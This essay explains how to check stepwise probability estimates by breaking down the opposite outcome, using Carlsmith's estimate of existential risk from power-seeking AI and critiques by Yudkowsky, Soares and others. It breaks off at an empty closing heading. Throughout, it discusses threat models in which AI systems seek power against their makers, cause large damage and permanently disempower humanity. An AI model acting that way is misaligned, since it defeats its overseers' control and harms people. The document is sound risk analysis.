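# Checking stepwise probability estimates by breaking down the opposite outcome

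## What a stepwise probability estimate is and how it goes wrong

To make a stepwise probability estimate, the estimator lists the things that would have to happen for an event to occur, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities together. Forecasters have applied the method to election campaigns, marketers use it to predict what share of a website's visitors will buy something, and researchers have used it to estimate the risk that advanced AI will do irreversible harm to humanity.

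Critics hold that the method tends to give answers that are too low. They accept the multiplication but object to the numbers people put into it and to how people interpret the result. One remedy they propose is to repeat the exercise for the opposite outcome. Someone who has estimated a small chance of catastrophe this way would also list what would have to go right for humanity to come through safely, multiply those probabilities, and check whether the two answers can both be true.

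### Conditional probabilities and the chain rule

A commuter rides a bus to the station to catch a train. Over 100 mornings, the bus is on time on 80, and she catches the train on 72 of those. The bus is late on the other 20 mornings, but she still catches the train on 4 of them because the train is late too.

The conditional probability of event B given event A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B among only the cases where A happens. If A is "the bus is on time" and B is "she catches the train", then P(B|A) is 72 out of 80, or 90%. Her overall chance of catching the train is 76 mornings out of 100, or 76%. The complement of an event is the opposite outcome. The two probabilities add up to one, so her chance of missing the train is 24%.

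The chain rule connects these quantities. For two events, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), which here gives 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, matching the direct count of 72 mornings. For three events, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B), and each further event adds a factor conditional on all the events before it. The rule holds whether or not the events influence one another, and they can be taken in any order. Starting from the train instead of the bus gives 0.76 × (72/76), which is also 0.72.

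So the multiplication is always valid, but a person can still use the wrong number in it or misread the result. Someone who multiplies 80% by 76%, her overall chance of catching the train, instead of by her chance when the bus is on time, gets 61% rather than 72%. Someone who gets 72% may still mistake it for her chance of catching the train, when it is the probability that the bus is on time *and* she catches the train. Her chance of catching the train is 76%, because on four mornings she catches it even though the bus isn't on time.

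### Carlsmith's six premises

Much of the argument about stepwise estimates concerns one example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith wrote it as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term prospects. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

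His argument has six premises, each a stage in the sense above and each conditional on the ones before it.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
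| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These are his figures from April 2021. He rounded their product to about 5%, and a year later he raised that estimate to more than 10%. He asked readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. When he used low-end and high-end values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were fresh in his mind. With an estimate this uncertain, a check means little unless it finds a large discrepancy.

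### Three errors

The best-known criticism of the method predates Carlsmith's report. In a March 2016 Facebook post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to listing several stages on the way to an outcome, assigning each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages at one half each. Yudkowsky attributed such small numbers to three errors, and Carlsmith listed all three as possible problems with his own estimate.

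One mistake is to update too little on the earlier stages. An estimator judging the fifth stage should picture a world in which the first four, some of them perhaps surprising, have already happened. If an unusual cause brought them about, that cause is probably still at work. The crude version of the mistake is to use the later stage's ordinary probability, like the 76% in the commuter's case. Yudkowsky thought that people who know the rule still make a subtler version, in which they imagine the earlier stages happening but change their minds far less than they would if they had watched them happen. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the same point against Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He argued that if the future matches the first one or two stages somebody named in advance, this is evidence that whoever made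 the list got something right, so the later probabilities should rise steeply.

Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) as a ridiculous case of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had conditioned every number on the earlier steps going well. For example, cryonics could fail because simulating a person turns out to be too expensive. That might look quite likely on its own, but a civilisation that had got far enough to try would very probably have cheap and powerful computers, so he gave this failure a low probability. This is proper conditioning, but Kaufman still thought it was hard enough to do that one should take predictions made this way less seriously.

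Some experimental evidence suggests that people under-react to things they merely suppose. Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024) found that people treated signals as less informative when the signals were hypothetical, so their answers departed from the rules of probability. People can also give too little weight to evidence they already have. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 survey of biases, describes an urn in which two thirds of the balls are one colour and one third another. If 20 draws give 12 red and 8 white, the correct odds that red is the majority colour are 16 to 1, but people's intuitive odds are far less extreme. The same survey also reports people giving evidence too much weight. Subjects who read an uninformative sketch of a man ignored what they knew about how many engineers and lawyers were in the group he came from. People therefore under-update in some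 tasks but not in all, and results from an urn task may not carry over to forecasts about 2070.

Updating too little on earlier stages makes the product too low if each stage makes the next more likely, and too high if each stage makes the next less likely. Both effects are plausible in Carlsmith's list at the step from a trillion dollars of damage to total loss of control. Damage on that scale would suggest that the technical problem is hard and that safeguards are poor, which should raise the probability of total loss of control. It might also frighten governments into recalls, bans and treaties, which should lower it. Critics who think the estimate is biased downward are in effect assuming that the common causes outweigh the corrective reactions.

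The next error is a reluctance to give very high probabilities. Soares wrote that an estimator who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages will drift towards about 1 in 2^*n*, whatever the subject. Three stages at 50% give 12.5%, and six give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. Probabilities well above 50% also shrink the total, though more slowly, and six stages at 80% give about 26%. To reach 90% overall, six equal stages must each be above 98%, and a person who has read about the dangers of overconfidence will hesitate to write 98% six times in a row. Yudkowsky added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

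Psychologists and economists have found this pull towards the middle in other settings. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, a first group of subjects chose cut-off values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that the odds of the true value lying on a given side were 9 to 1. A second group saw those values and judged the odds. Their median answer was 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident and the second somewhat underconfident, so much of the difference came from how the question was asked. Someone filling in a list of stages is in the second group's position, because she is given an event and has to judge its probability. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, found that people who are unsure how to work out an answer give responses closer to an intermediate option. In a summary of that research, they show that estimates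 of stock returns, inflation and the distribution of income are biased towards 50:50.

But a squeeze towards the middle raises low probabilities as well as lowering high ones. If the true chance of some stage is 5% and the estimator won't go below 20%, the product comes out too high. The 1 in 2^*n* argument therefore shows a downward bias only where the correct conditional probabilities are mostly high, and the two sides disagree about whether they are. Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came largely from the format, noting that it falls between the roughly 1.5% that six "reasonably uncertain" stages would give and the 12.5% that three would give. This seems like weak evidence, because Carlsmith's total is about three times the 1.6% benchmark for a six-stage list, and he gives reasons for each of his individual figures, which range from 40% to 95%. Some of those figures may still be too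 low, but showing that requires an argument about those particular stages.

The remaining error is to overlook routes to the outcome that skip a stage, like the four mornings when the commuter's bus was late and she caught the train anyway. The probability that the product misses in this way is its leakage:

P(outcome) = P(outcome, with every stage met) + P(outcome, with at least one stage not met)

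A correctly computed product covers only the first term. Leakage can never be negative, so omitting it always lowers the estimate, which is not true of the other two errors. Carlsmith accepted that his figures were lower bounds for this reason. He noted that people might deploy a dangerous system by accident even though it did not look attractive to deploy, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He would have added perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. He kept the correction small because he thought his premises captured most of what he was unsure about, and said he would feel a lot less worried if he learned that one of them was false.

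How much probability a stepwise estimate misses depends on its list of conditions. Kaufman deliberately left alternative routes out of his cryonics estimate because the ones people had suggested to him seemed far less likely than the main path. He put physical revival, as opposed to scanning and simulation, at under 0.1%. If the listed conditions are only loosely relevant and none is strictly required, the estimate could easily miss half the probability or more.

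### The case for keeping the stages

Yudkowsky advised avoiding this style of reasoning altogether. Carlsmith replied that an argument compressed into very few premises, or a forecast of the conclusion with no premises at all, can hide real conjunctions, meaning separate things that all have to happen. A bias in one method does not show that another method is better, and some events do need many things to go a certain way. In his replies to Soares, he gave the deliberately silly example that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone estimating the probability of that ought to break it into steps and multiply. He thought the skill lies in splitting an argument into the steps that are really separate, so that the list shows as much conjunction as the argument contains and no more.

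The laboratory evidence supports him on this point. Tversky and Kahneman report a study in which subjects could bet on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row (replacing the marble each time) from a bag that was 90% red. The single draw has a probability of 0.50 and the run of seven 0.48, yet a significant majority preferred the run. They suggest that people start from the 90% and do not adjust down far enough. *Unlikely Conjunctions* (1985), from the Oregon research group Decision Research, asked people for the probability that three independent events would all occur. This can never be higher than the probability of the least likely event, but fewer than half consistently kept their answers within that limit, and the group as a whole greatly overestimated the combined chance. The events in both studies were independent, however, so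 nobody had to work out how far one stage should change their estimate for the next. The results therefore provide little evidence about the kind of mistake that Yudkowsky put first.

An estimator can err in either direction, and dropping the stages replaces one set of errors with another. The proposed checks keep the original list of stages and compare it with something else. Building a separate chain of stages for the opposite outcome mainly tests for reluctance to give high probabilities. If that habit lowers any long product, it will also lower the product for survival, and the two products will add up to less than one. Comparing the product with a direct estimate of the final outcome tests for skipped stages, since a direct estimate is supposed to cover every route. Reordering or regrouping the stages tests for poor updating. Correct conditional probabilities give the same product in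 any order, so if the product changes with the order, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

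## Restating the same stages as reasons for survival

Before drawing up a new list for the opposite outcome, an estimator can negate each stage on the original list. "There will be strong incentives to build these systems" becomes "there won't be strong incentives to build these systems", and each negated stage is a reason why the catastrophe might not happen. Because the catastrophe required every stage on the original list, one true negation is enough for survival.

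The two lists are tied together by De Morgan's law, a basic rule of logic:

not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C)

Both sides describe the same event, so both have the probability 1 − P(A and B and C). The estimator can't reach that figure by adding up the negated lines as they stand, because several of them could be true at once. She has to count each line only in the cases where all the lines before it are false. If a, b and c are the conditional probabilities of the original stages, the sum is

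(1 − a) + a(1 − b) + ab(1 − c) = 1 − abc

Anyone who replaces a with 1 − a, and does the same for the other stages, will get exactly one minus her old product, however bad her numbers were, because the terms in the middle cancel.

For the commuter, the two negated lines are "the bus is late" (20%) and "the bus is on time but she misses the train" (80% × 10%, or 8%). They total 28%, or 100% minus the earlier 72%. The true figure is 24%. The negated list is four points too high because it counts the four mornings of leakage as misses, and the product was four points too low for the same reason.

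### Carlsmith's positive version

Carlsmith included such a restatement in the appendix to his report, alongside some three-premise versions of the argument. He labelled it "same-length positive" and gave each reason a probability assuming that none of the earlier ones holds.

| Reason (before 2070) | Probability, if no earlier reason holds | Points added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| It won't be both possible and affordable to build such systems | 35% | 35.0 | 35.0% |
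| There won't be strong incentives to build them | 20% | 13.0 | 48.0% |
| Safe systems won't be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy | 60% | 31.2 | 79.2% |
| The systems won't seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 35% | 7.3 | 86.5% |
| The power-seeking won't grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 60% | 8.1 | 94.6% |
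| That loss of power won't amount to an existential catastrophe | 5% | 0.3 | 94.9% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 95% and described it as the probability of avoiding scenarios like the one in his report, which is a narrower claim than survival. Most of his optimism comes from the first and third lines, which account for 66 of the 95 points, so they are the best place to start for a reader who wants to dispute the total.

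The match between 5% and 95% is no evidence that either is right, because every figure in the table is 100% minus a figure in his main list. If he had put premise 3 at 90% instead of 40%, the product would have been 11.6% and the negated list would have given 88.4%, which also match. Nate Silver's forecast for Donald Trump would have passed the same check. Six reasons why Trump might fail, at one half each, give a 98% chance that he fails, which matches the 2% chance that he succeeds. Yudkowsky pointed out that when Trump had got through four of the six stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets were at 74%.

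Carlsmith wrote that he had tried to make his probabilities consistent across all the versions of the argument. He doubted that restating it did much to prevent bias, especially since he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, but he added in a footnote that he had found the cross-checking at least somewhat helpful. Any disagreement between his first answers to the two lists would have been informative, but the published figures are the ones he settled on afterwards.

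### What a second set of answers can reveal

Restating the stages as reasons for survival can reveal effects of wording when someone estimates the negated claims afresh instead of subtracting the original estimates from 100%. In his replies to Soares's comments, Carlsmith said he had in mind people who assign low probabilities to any claim because they think it virtuous to be sceptical. Such a person might give 40% to "safe systems will be much harder to build" and, on another occasion, 40% to "safe systems won't be much harder to build". She would look like an optimist if given a list of steps to catastrophe, but like a pessimist if given a list of reasons for survival.

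Wording seems to matter in this debate. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2021 forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, pointed out that giving a 5% chance of disaster by 2070 means being about 95% confident that there won't be one, which struck him as "an awful lot of confidence". He thought people writing about AI risk tended to treat a high probability of catastrophe as extreme and a low one as conservative, though either can be overconfident. In *AI Survival Stories*, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne make a related case for starting from survival. They argue that people naturally dismiss a story of destruction as speculative, but when asked how humanity will survive, they have to defend a story of their own, which may be just as speculative. The paper offers four such stories: science hits a barrier, humanity bans the research, the systems' goals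 don't lead them to destroy us, or we reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would.

To get some value from the check, an estimator could proceed like this:

1. Write out the negated list in plain words, with the same dates and thresholds as the original and with each condition spelled out ("if permission has been granted, the builders won't finish by April").
2. Put the first set of figures away. Answer the new list on another day, or give it to someone who hasn't seen them.
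3. Compare the answers line by line before working out any totals. Each pair should add up to 100%.
4. Where a pair doesn't, write down the reasons behind both answers and only then choose a figure. Keep a record of the originals.

Suppose a museum director wants to know whether a new wing will open on time. She gives a 70% chance that planning permission arrives by September, 60% that the builders then finish by April, and 80% that the inspectors then pass the building on their first visit. The product is 34%. A week later, without looking at those numbers, she estimates the chance of each stage going wrong: 30% that permission doesn't arrive in time, 20% that the builders then run late, and 15% that the inspectors then find a fault. The chance that at least one of these happens is 30% + 14% + 8.4%, or about 52%, so her two answers add up to 86% instead of 100%.

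Most of the missing 14 points come from her answers about the builders, which add up to only 80%, compared with 100% for permission and 95% for the inspectors. When she asked herself whether the builders would finish, she thought of building projects that had overrun, but when she asked whether they would be late, she remembered that this firm had done its last two jobs for her on schedule. Both facts are relevant, and each answer had used only one of them. She settles on 70% for the builders and leaves the other two stages alone, which raises her estimate of the chance of opening on time to 39%.

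A gap of five points on one line is probably noise. Carlsmith's estimate shifted with his mood, and anyone answering on a different day will give somewhat different figures even if the wording has no effect. Handing the list to a colleague avoids the problem of memory, but the colleague's figures may differ because they disagree about the builders. With enough people, the estimator can give each version to a randomly chosen half and compare the averages.

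Even fresh answers can't expose a pull towards the middle, because it affects both lists equally. Suppose the right figure for each of the museum's three stages is 90%, which makes the chance of opening on time 73%, but the director is reluctant to go above 70%. She gets 34%. On the negated list, the right figure for each line is 10%, but she is equally reluctant to go below 30%, so she gets a 66% chance of not opening on time. The two results add up to 100%, yet each is wrong by 39 points.

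The same goes for updating too little on earlier stages. "None of the earlier reasons for survival has held" and "all the earlier stages have happened" describe the same world. Someone who doesn't properly imagine it will probably make the same mistake on both lists.

### Soares's objection

Soares focused on how "reasonable uncertainty" pulls each estimate towards 50%. This pulls the product of *n* stages towards 1 in 2^*n*, and the total for the negated list towards (2^*n* − 1)/2^*n*, which is 63/64 (98.4%) for six stages and 7/8 (87.5%) for three. The restatement therefore repeats the original bias, overestimating the chance of survival by as much as the original list underestimated the chance of catastrophe. He found it "no consolation" that Carlsmith's 5% turned into 95%.

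Carlsmith replied that he had meant the positive version mainly for framing effects. Soares had allowed for this, and said his criticism would then apply to the main argument and not to the appendix. So they largely agree about what a negated list can do, but disagree about whether Carlsmith's six figures are too close to the middle, which the negated list can't help settle. Soares wanted a different kind of list, of things that must *all* go right for humanity to survive.

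A more recent estimate shows that starting from survival doesn't prevent the error either. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave five reasons why misaligned AI might not destroy or disempower humanity. He gave them probabilities of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, each assuming that the earlier ones fail, which leaves a 2.6% chance of catastrophe. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had anticipated the charge and answered that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages. Even if he conditioned well, catastrophe on his list still requires all five reasons to fail, just as it would if he had listed those failures as steps towards doom.

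Harms also objected that some of the reasons might hold and still not save anyone. An AI could be faithful to its owners and help them commit some horrific act. The blogger had separately put misuse at 8%, three times his figure for misalignment. This is leakage again, and the negated wording makes it easier to spot because each line now amounts to a claim that something is enough for survival. A reader who sees "There won't be strong incentives to build these systems, so we'll be fine" can object that somebody might build one anyway.

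In the discussion of his draft, Carlsmith said that line and the one about safe systems being no harder to build were the most likely to be true in a world that still ends in catastrophe. He doubted that such worlds made up more than half of the risk, a much looser limit than the one or two percentage points he suggested in the report. He also said his appendix did not address the problem.

### When alternatives make a number too high

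Listing many routes to an outcome raises its estimated probability, whether the outcome is survival, as here, or catastrophe. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five groups. Four involve an intent to kill, held by a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself, and the fifth involves no such intent. Humanity has to avoid all five, so De Morgan's law is applied in the other direction.

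Suppose an estimator gives each of the five groups a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones haven't happened. Each estimate might seem modest, but together they give a 41% chance that at least one happens. If the right figure was 2% each, the total should have been just under 10%. A forecaster commenting on Carlsmith's draft similarly warned that people can reason that there are several paths to an outcome, that none of them seems too improbable, and that the outcome must therefore be very likely. Harms, who thinks the risk is high, gives an exaggerated example of the same problem. Someone is asked whether humanity will survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years, and answers 99% for each year because that feels reasonable. Those answers imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone, even though nobody has thought about the risk in particular years such as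 2093.

Overlap between the routes can inflate the total further if the estimator adds their probabilities. Assigning each scenario to the first group that fits it avoids this double counting, as Critch and Tsimerman point out, but it doesn't correct a figure that was already too high.

Lists of alternatives can also be too short. Leonard Dung, commenting on the four survival stories, argued that they leave out worlds in which many powerful AI systems, some of them hostile to human goals, keep one another in check. Leaving out a way to survive makes catastrophe look more likely than it is. Adding "any other way we survive" makes the list logically complete, but nobody can estimate the probability of that category without some idea of what is in it. Dung concluded that lists of survival stories tend to overestimate the risk and lists of destruction stories tend to underestimate it. This is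 true of omissions, but an estimator who also gives a middling 50% to each of four survival stories that should get 10% will arrive at a 6% risk instead of 66%, and a few forgotten stories are unlikely to account for a gap that large.

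## Building a separate chain of stages for survival

The list that Soares wanted starts from the good outcome and asks what it depends on. He sketched one in his comments on Carlsmith's report. In his example, humanity makes it to 2070 only if all three of these are true:

- we have at least 20 years to prepare;
- alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, turns out to be fairly easy;
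- the research culture takes alignment seriously and is competent about it.

Someone trying to look suitably uncertain might put these requirements at 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%. Soares said these weren't his numbers and that he wanted to show what it is like to argue for survival from a list of requirements. None of the three figures is below 50%, yet together they imply a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith's six figures look about as moderate but imply a 5% chance. Soares argued that an estimator should multiply the stages for both outcomes and then reconcile the results, so that the answer doesn't depend on which outcome is broken into stages.

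Unlike a negated list, a survival chain needs new material. Negating the commuter's two stages gave two separate ways to miss the train, either of which was enough. In a chain for missing the train, the bus must be late and the train must leave on time. The bus was late on 20 mornings and the train left on time on 16 of those, so the product is 20% × 80%, or 16%. Her true chance of missing the train is 24%, because she also missed it on eight mornings when the bus was on time. Those eight mornings are leakage from the new chain. The train's punctuality isn't in her original list, so she has to estimate it separately, and that estimate can be inconsistent with her earlier ones.

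### Drawing up the chain

Soares gave an example and no instructions. The exchange that followed, and later attempts at the same thing, suggest this order of work:

1. Define the good outcome and its date, so that it is the exact opposite of the outcome in the original estimate.
2. Ask what that outcome requires, working backwards from it with the original list out of sight.
3. Test each condition for necessity. Imagine that it fails while everything else on the list holds, and ask whether humanity might still come through.
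4. Put the conditions in order, starting with any that affect several of the others.
5. Estimate each one given that the earlier ones hold.
6. Estimate the leakage, which here is the probability that humanity survives although at least one condition fails.

A survival chain can only check an estimate that uses the same definition of survival, and writers on AI risk define it differently. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as lost if people can no longer make meaningful choices about their own lives, but not if AI systems merely hold political control. They look a few thousand years ahead. Carlsmith looks only as far as 2070 and treats humanity's permanent loss of power as very likely to be a catastrophe.

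The 2070 cutoff can also mislead, because if nobody builds the dangerous systems before then, humanity reaches 2070 however hard alignment is and whatever researchers are like. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that the systems would not be built by that date. The simplest approach is to set those worlds aside, build the chain only for worlds in which the systems arrive, and add the others back at the end.

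Testing whether a condition is necessary is harder than it looks. "At least 20 years" is strictly necessary only if 19 years would end in catastrophe even with fairly easy alignment and competent researchers, and few people would claim that. When a condition isn't strictly necessary, the estimator can loosen it, merge it with another that could make up for it, or keep it and accept more leakage.

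Alex Lintz's model in *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* is an example of merging. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Inspired by a conversation with Soares, Lintz named three things that success depends on: technical alignment, careful decisions about what AI to deploy, and coordination between the organisations able to deploy it. Humanity needs a little of each, but a lot of one can replace much of another. He suggested picturing a target of 100 points, which humanity might reach with 33, 33 and 34 or with 90, 5 and 5. Progress in one area can also make another easier. If researchers learned to read an AI's intentions reliably, that might score 60 points for technical alignment, and another 60 for deployment decisions would take little extra effort because decision-makers could see whether a system was safe.

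Lintz warned against multiplying three chances of 10% to get the odds of success, since the three tend to succeed or fail together. In his model, the only real requirement is that the points reach 100. The drawback of merging conditions this way is that "enough goes right in total" means nearly the same as "humanity survives". An estimator who loosens every condition that far has abandoned the chain and is estimating survival directly.

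The order of the stages matters because some conditional probabilities are easier to judge than others. The 60% for a competent research culture should be its probability given 20 years to prepare and fairly easy alignment. Twenty years would give the field time to mature, while an easy problem might make researchers complacent. If the competence of governments and companies affects every stage, it should come first so that each later estimate can be conditioned on it.

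### How much probability leaks

Carlsmith found Soares's example helpful, but replied that its conclusion depends on whether humanity really needs all three things, and that the probability of this "pretty clearly shouldn't be 100%". Humanity has some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare. A research community that isn't very competent might still solve a fairly easy version of the problem.

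Let S stand for survival and N for all the listed conditions holding. Then

P(S) = P(N) × P(S|N) + P(not N) × P(S|not N)

The product of the chain is P(N), which is 22.5% here. It equals the chance of survival only in special cases, such as when humanity is certain to survive if all the conditions hold and certain not to if any of them fails. Suppose instead that it has a 90% chance of surviving when they all hold and a 30% chance when at least one doesn't:

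0.225 × 0.90 + 0.775 × 0.30 = 0.2025 + 0.2325 = 0.435

The chance of survival is 43.5%, almost twice the product, and more than half of it is leakage.

The answer depends mostly on the 30%, because it applies to 77.5% of the possibilities. If that figure is zero, the chance of survival is about 20%. At 10% it is 28%, at 50% it is 59%, and at 70% it is nearly 75%. Raising the 90% to 100% adds only a little over two points. An estimator could refine the three conditions carefully and still have an answer that mostly reflects her guess at the last step.

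She can do better than guess by dividing the leakage by which condition fails first. The survival figures below are invented, but they show how a 30% figure might come about in worlds where the systems arrive before 2070.

| Where the chain breaks | Probability | Chance of survival in that case | Points of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are fewer than 20 years to prepare | 50% | 25% | 12.5 |
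| There is enough time, but alignment is hard | 12.5% | 20% | 2.5 |
| There is enough time and alignment is fairly easy, but the research culture isn't competent | 15% | 55% | 8.25 |
| Any of these | 77.5% | 30% | 23.25 |

Each line now describes a world that readers can picture and argue about. More than half of the leakage comes from worlds with too little time, so a reader who thinks the deadline is decisive, or that it hardly matters, should start there. The overall estimate must also include the worlds without dangerous systems. If those worlds have a 35% chance, and humanity reaches 2070 in all of them, the overall chance of survival is 35% + 65% × 43.5%, or about 63%.

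Carlsmith also wondered what "the probability that you need all three" could mean. He already gave survival some chance in worlds where a condition fails, so for him the claim that humanity needs all three was false, and he disliked putting probabilities on his own probabilities. He thought it might mean the chance that, after some further thought, he would become confident that failing any of the three meant doom. The formula avoids this problem because it uses the probability of survival when a condition fails.

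No list of conditions will capture all the leakage. According to a summary of Soares's replies to Carlsmith, most of his hope for the future lies in surprises he hasn't thought of. These can't appear as conditions in a chain, since nobody has described them. For a pessimist, leakage may make up most of the chance of survival, and an estimator who leaves it out as a minor correction will be even more pessimistic than Soares.

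### Lifland's win conditions

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, proposed changing the survival question to ask how likely humanity is to reach a "win condition". Players of strategy board games often look for win conditions, which are positions from which they would feel confident of winning although the game isn't over. For humanity, this would be a position in which the chance of anyone creating a dangerous misaligned system is close to zero. A temporary one might be enough. For example, the major developers could slow down, use safer kinds of AI to catch anybody building the dangerous kind, and spend the time on alignment research.

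His reason was that many actors could deploy dangerous systems. He thought Carlsmith's premises prompt readers to imagine a particular system, or set of systems, and ask how likely it is to disempower humanity. But safety requires that nobody deploys one that does. If ten organisations can each build such a system, and each independently has a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all ten avoid it is about 60%. (If they rely on the same safety methods, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the figure will be closer to 95%.) With so many actors, some of the premises may deserve very high probabilities, which readers hesitate to give.

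Carlsmith's wording allows for many actors. His fourth premise is that "some" deployed systems will seek power in harmful ways, and his fifth concerns how far the power-seeking grows in aggregate. Lifland accepted that the framing should technically be fine. He objected to what readers picture when they read it, but he offered no experiment to show that they picture it.

Carlsmith answered that the new question is too broad, because whether humanity reaches a near-ideal state depends on whether people misuse AI that works as intended, whether the future turns out mediocre without any obvious disaster, and whether some unrelated catastrophe comes first. He agreed that his report could say more about the need for a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity. Lifland conceded that risks unrelated to AI were outside the report's scope, but maintained that forecasters need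 to know which states are stable enough to prevent a catastrophe, whether or not they are ideal.

That narrower version answers most of Carlsmith's objection, but a stable safe state by 2070 still isn't the complement of catastrophe by 2070, because humanity could reach that year with neither. A forecaster can consistently give 40% to the stable state, 10% to catastrophe and 50% to an unresolved situation, so she can't treat the 60% outside the stable state as the risk of catastrophe by 2070. The question is better suited to estimates with no end date, since a dangerous situation can't stay unresolved forever.

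Lifland said that he or his forecasting group, Samotsvety, might publish forecasts in this form within a few months. That September, Samotsvety (2022) published forecasts that included the probability of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, which is again a question about catastrophe. The forecasters did not have time to write down their reasons.

### Soares's longer list

Soares laid out a fuller model in July 2022, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, which he posted under the name So8res. People kept telling him that he seemed to think humanity would somehow manage to hit the narrow target of catastrophe. He answered that survival was the narrow target, and listed 15 things that have to go right, in three groups:

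- In the wider world, there has to be some way of using early AGI that stops anyone from destroying the world, and a leading organisation has to know of it and accept it. At least one such organisation needs enough time to build AGI, align it and put it to use, which probably means a lead of several years or cautious, friendly rivals. Governments mustn't get in the way.
- In technical research, the people working on alignment have to be central to how AGI gets built. They have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and their work has to be productive. The problems must allow many people's efforts to add up, or require few steps in sequence, unless the researchers have a great deal of time. They also have to do much of the work before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying a misaligned one until they finish.
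- Inside the organisation that gets there first, the teams have to care about alignment in the right way. Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones, probably under great pressure, and somebody has to notice the warning signs. The team mustn't split up in a way that spreads the technology, mustn't leak it, and mustn't give away the insights behind its lead.

Soares called this a toy model and gave no figures for the separate items, only an overall chance of ruin above 90%. With a list this long, small changes in the probability of each item greatly change the result. Fifteen conditions at 90% each give a 21% chance that all of them hold, and at 80% each they give 3.5%.

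Soares expected readers to accuse him of the "dual fallacy", which is his own criticism of Carlsmith applied to his chain of stages for survival. He agreed that the conditions are correlated, so survival is more likely than the product of their separate probabilities. They are correlated because they depend on how competently humanity behaves. If humanity solves one of these problems, it is more likely to solve the rest. Soares thought the American government's handling of COVID-19 showed how competent our world is.

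A common cause like this can change the answer enormously. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is competent about AGI, in which case each of the 15 conditions has a 97% chance of holding. Otherwise each has a 50% chance. On average, a single condition has a 54.7% chance, and multiplying 15 of those together gives about 0.01%. The correct figure is 10% × 0.97^15, or 6.3%, plus a negligible amount from the incompetent worlds. Multiplying the averages therefore gives a result that is too low by a factor of more than 500. An estimator who makes competence the first condition of the chain will avoid most of this error.

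Soares went further and said that adding more problems could never push his estimate below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. This holds only if a competent world would solve practically all of the problems. In the example, lengthening the list to 50 conditions would lower the 6.3% to 2.2%.

He acknowledged that humanity could survive without passing every stage. Excellent technical solutions might make up for badly run teams or poor coordination between countries. Humanity might also avoid the alignment problem, for instance by learning to copy human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI. The probability of survival can't be lower than the chance of avoiding the problem, however many stages are added to the list. He considered these outcomes unlikely.

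A commenter called titotal pointed out that the list assumes an early AI that turned against humanity would win. Without that assumption, a failure to align the first AGI might lead to a fight that people survive. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended it by arguing that human intelligence is easy to surpass. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed some 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about three days of playing against itself. Bensinger recognised that success at a board game is only a hint about what would happen in a real conflict, and he relied more on his view that human brains are poorly suited to science and mathematics. In terms of the formula, the two disagreed about P(S|not N), the same figure that decided the result in the three-condition example.

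Another forum post, *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, questions individual items on the list. It gives a probability of more than 95% that there is a workable way to use early AGI, given that the other conditions hold, and it treats the condition that AGI projects include alignment researchers as basically already met. Items like these make the list longer without making survival much less likely.

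### Which side deserves the chain

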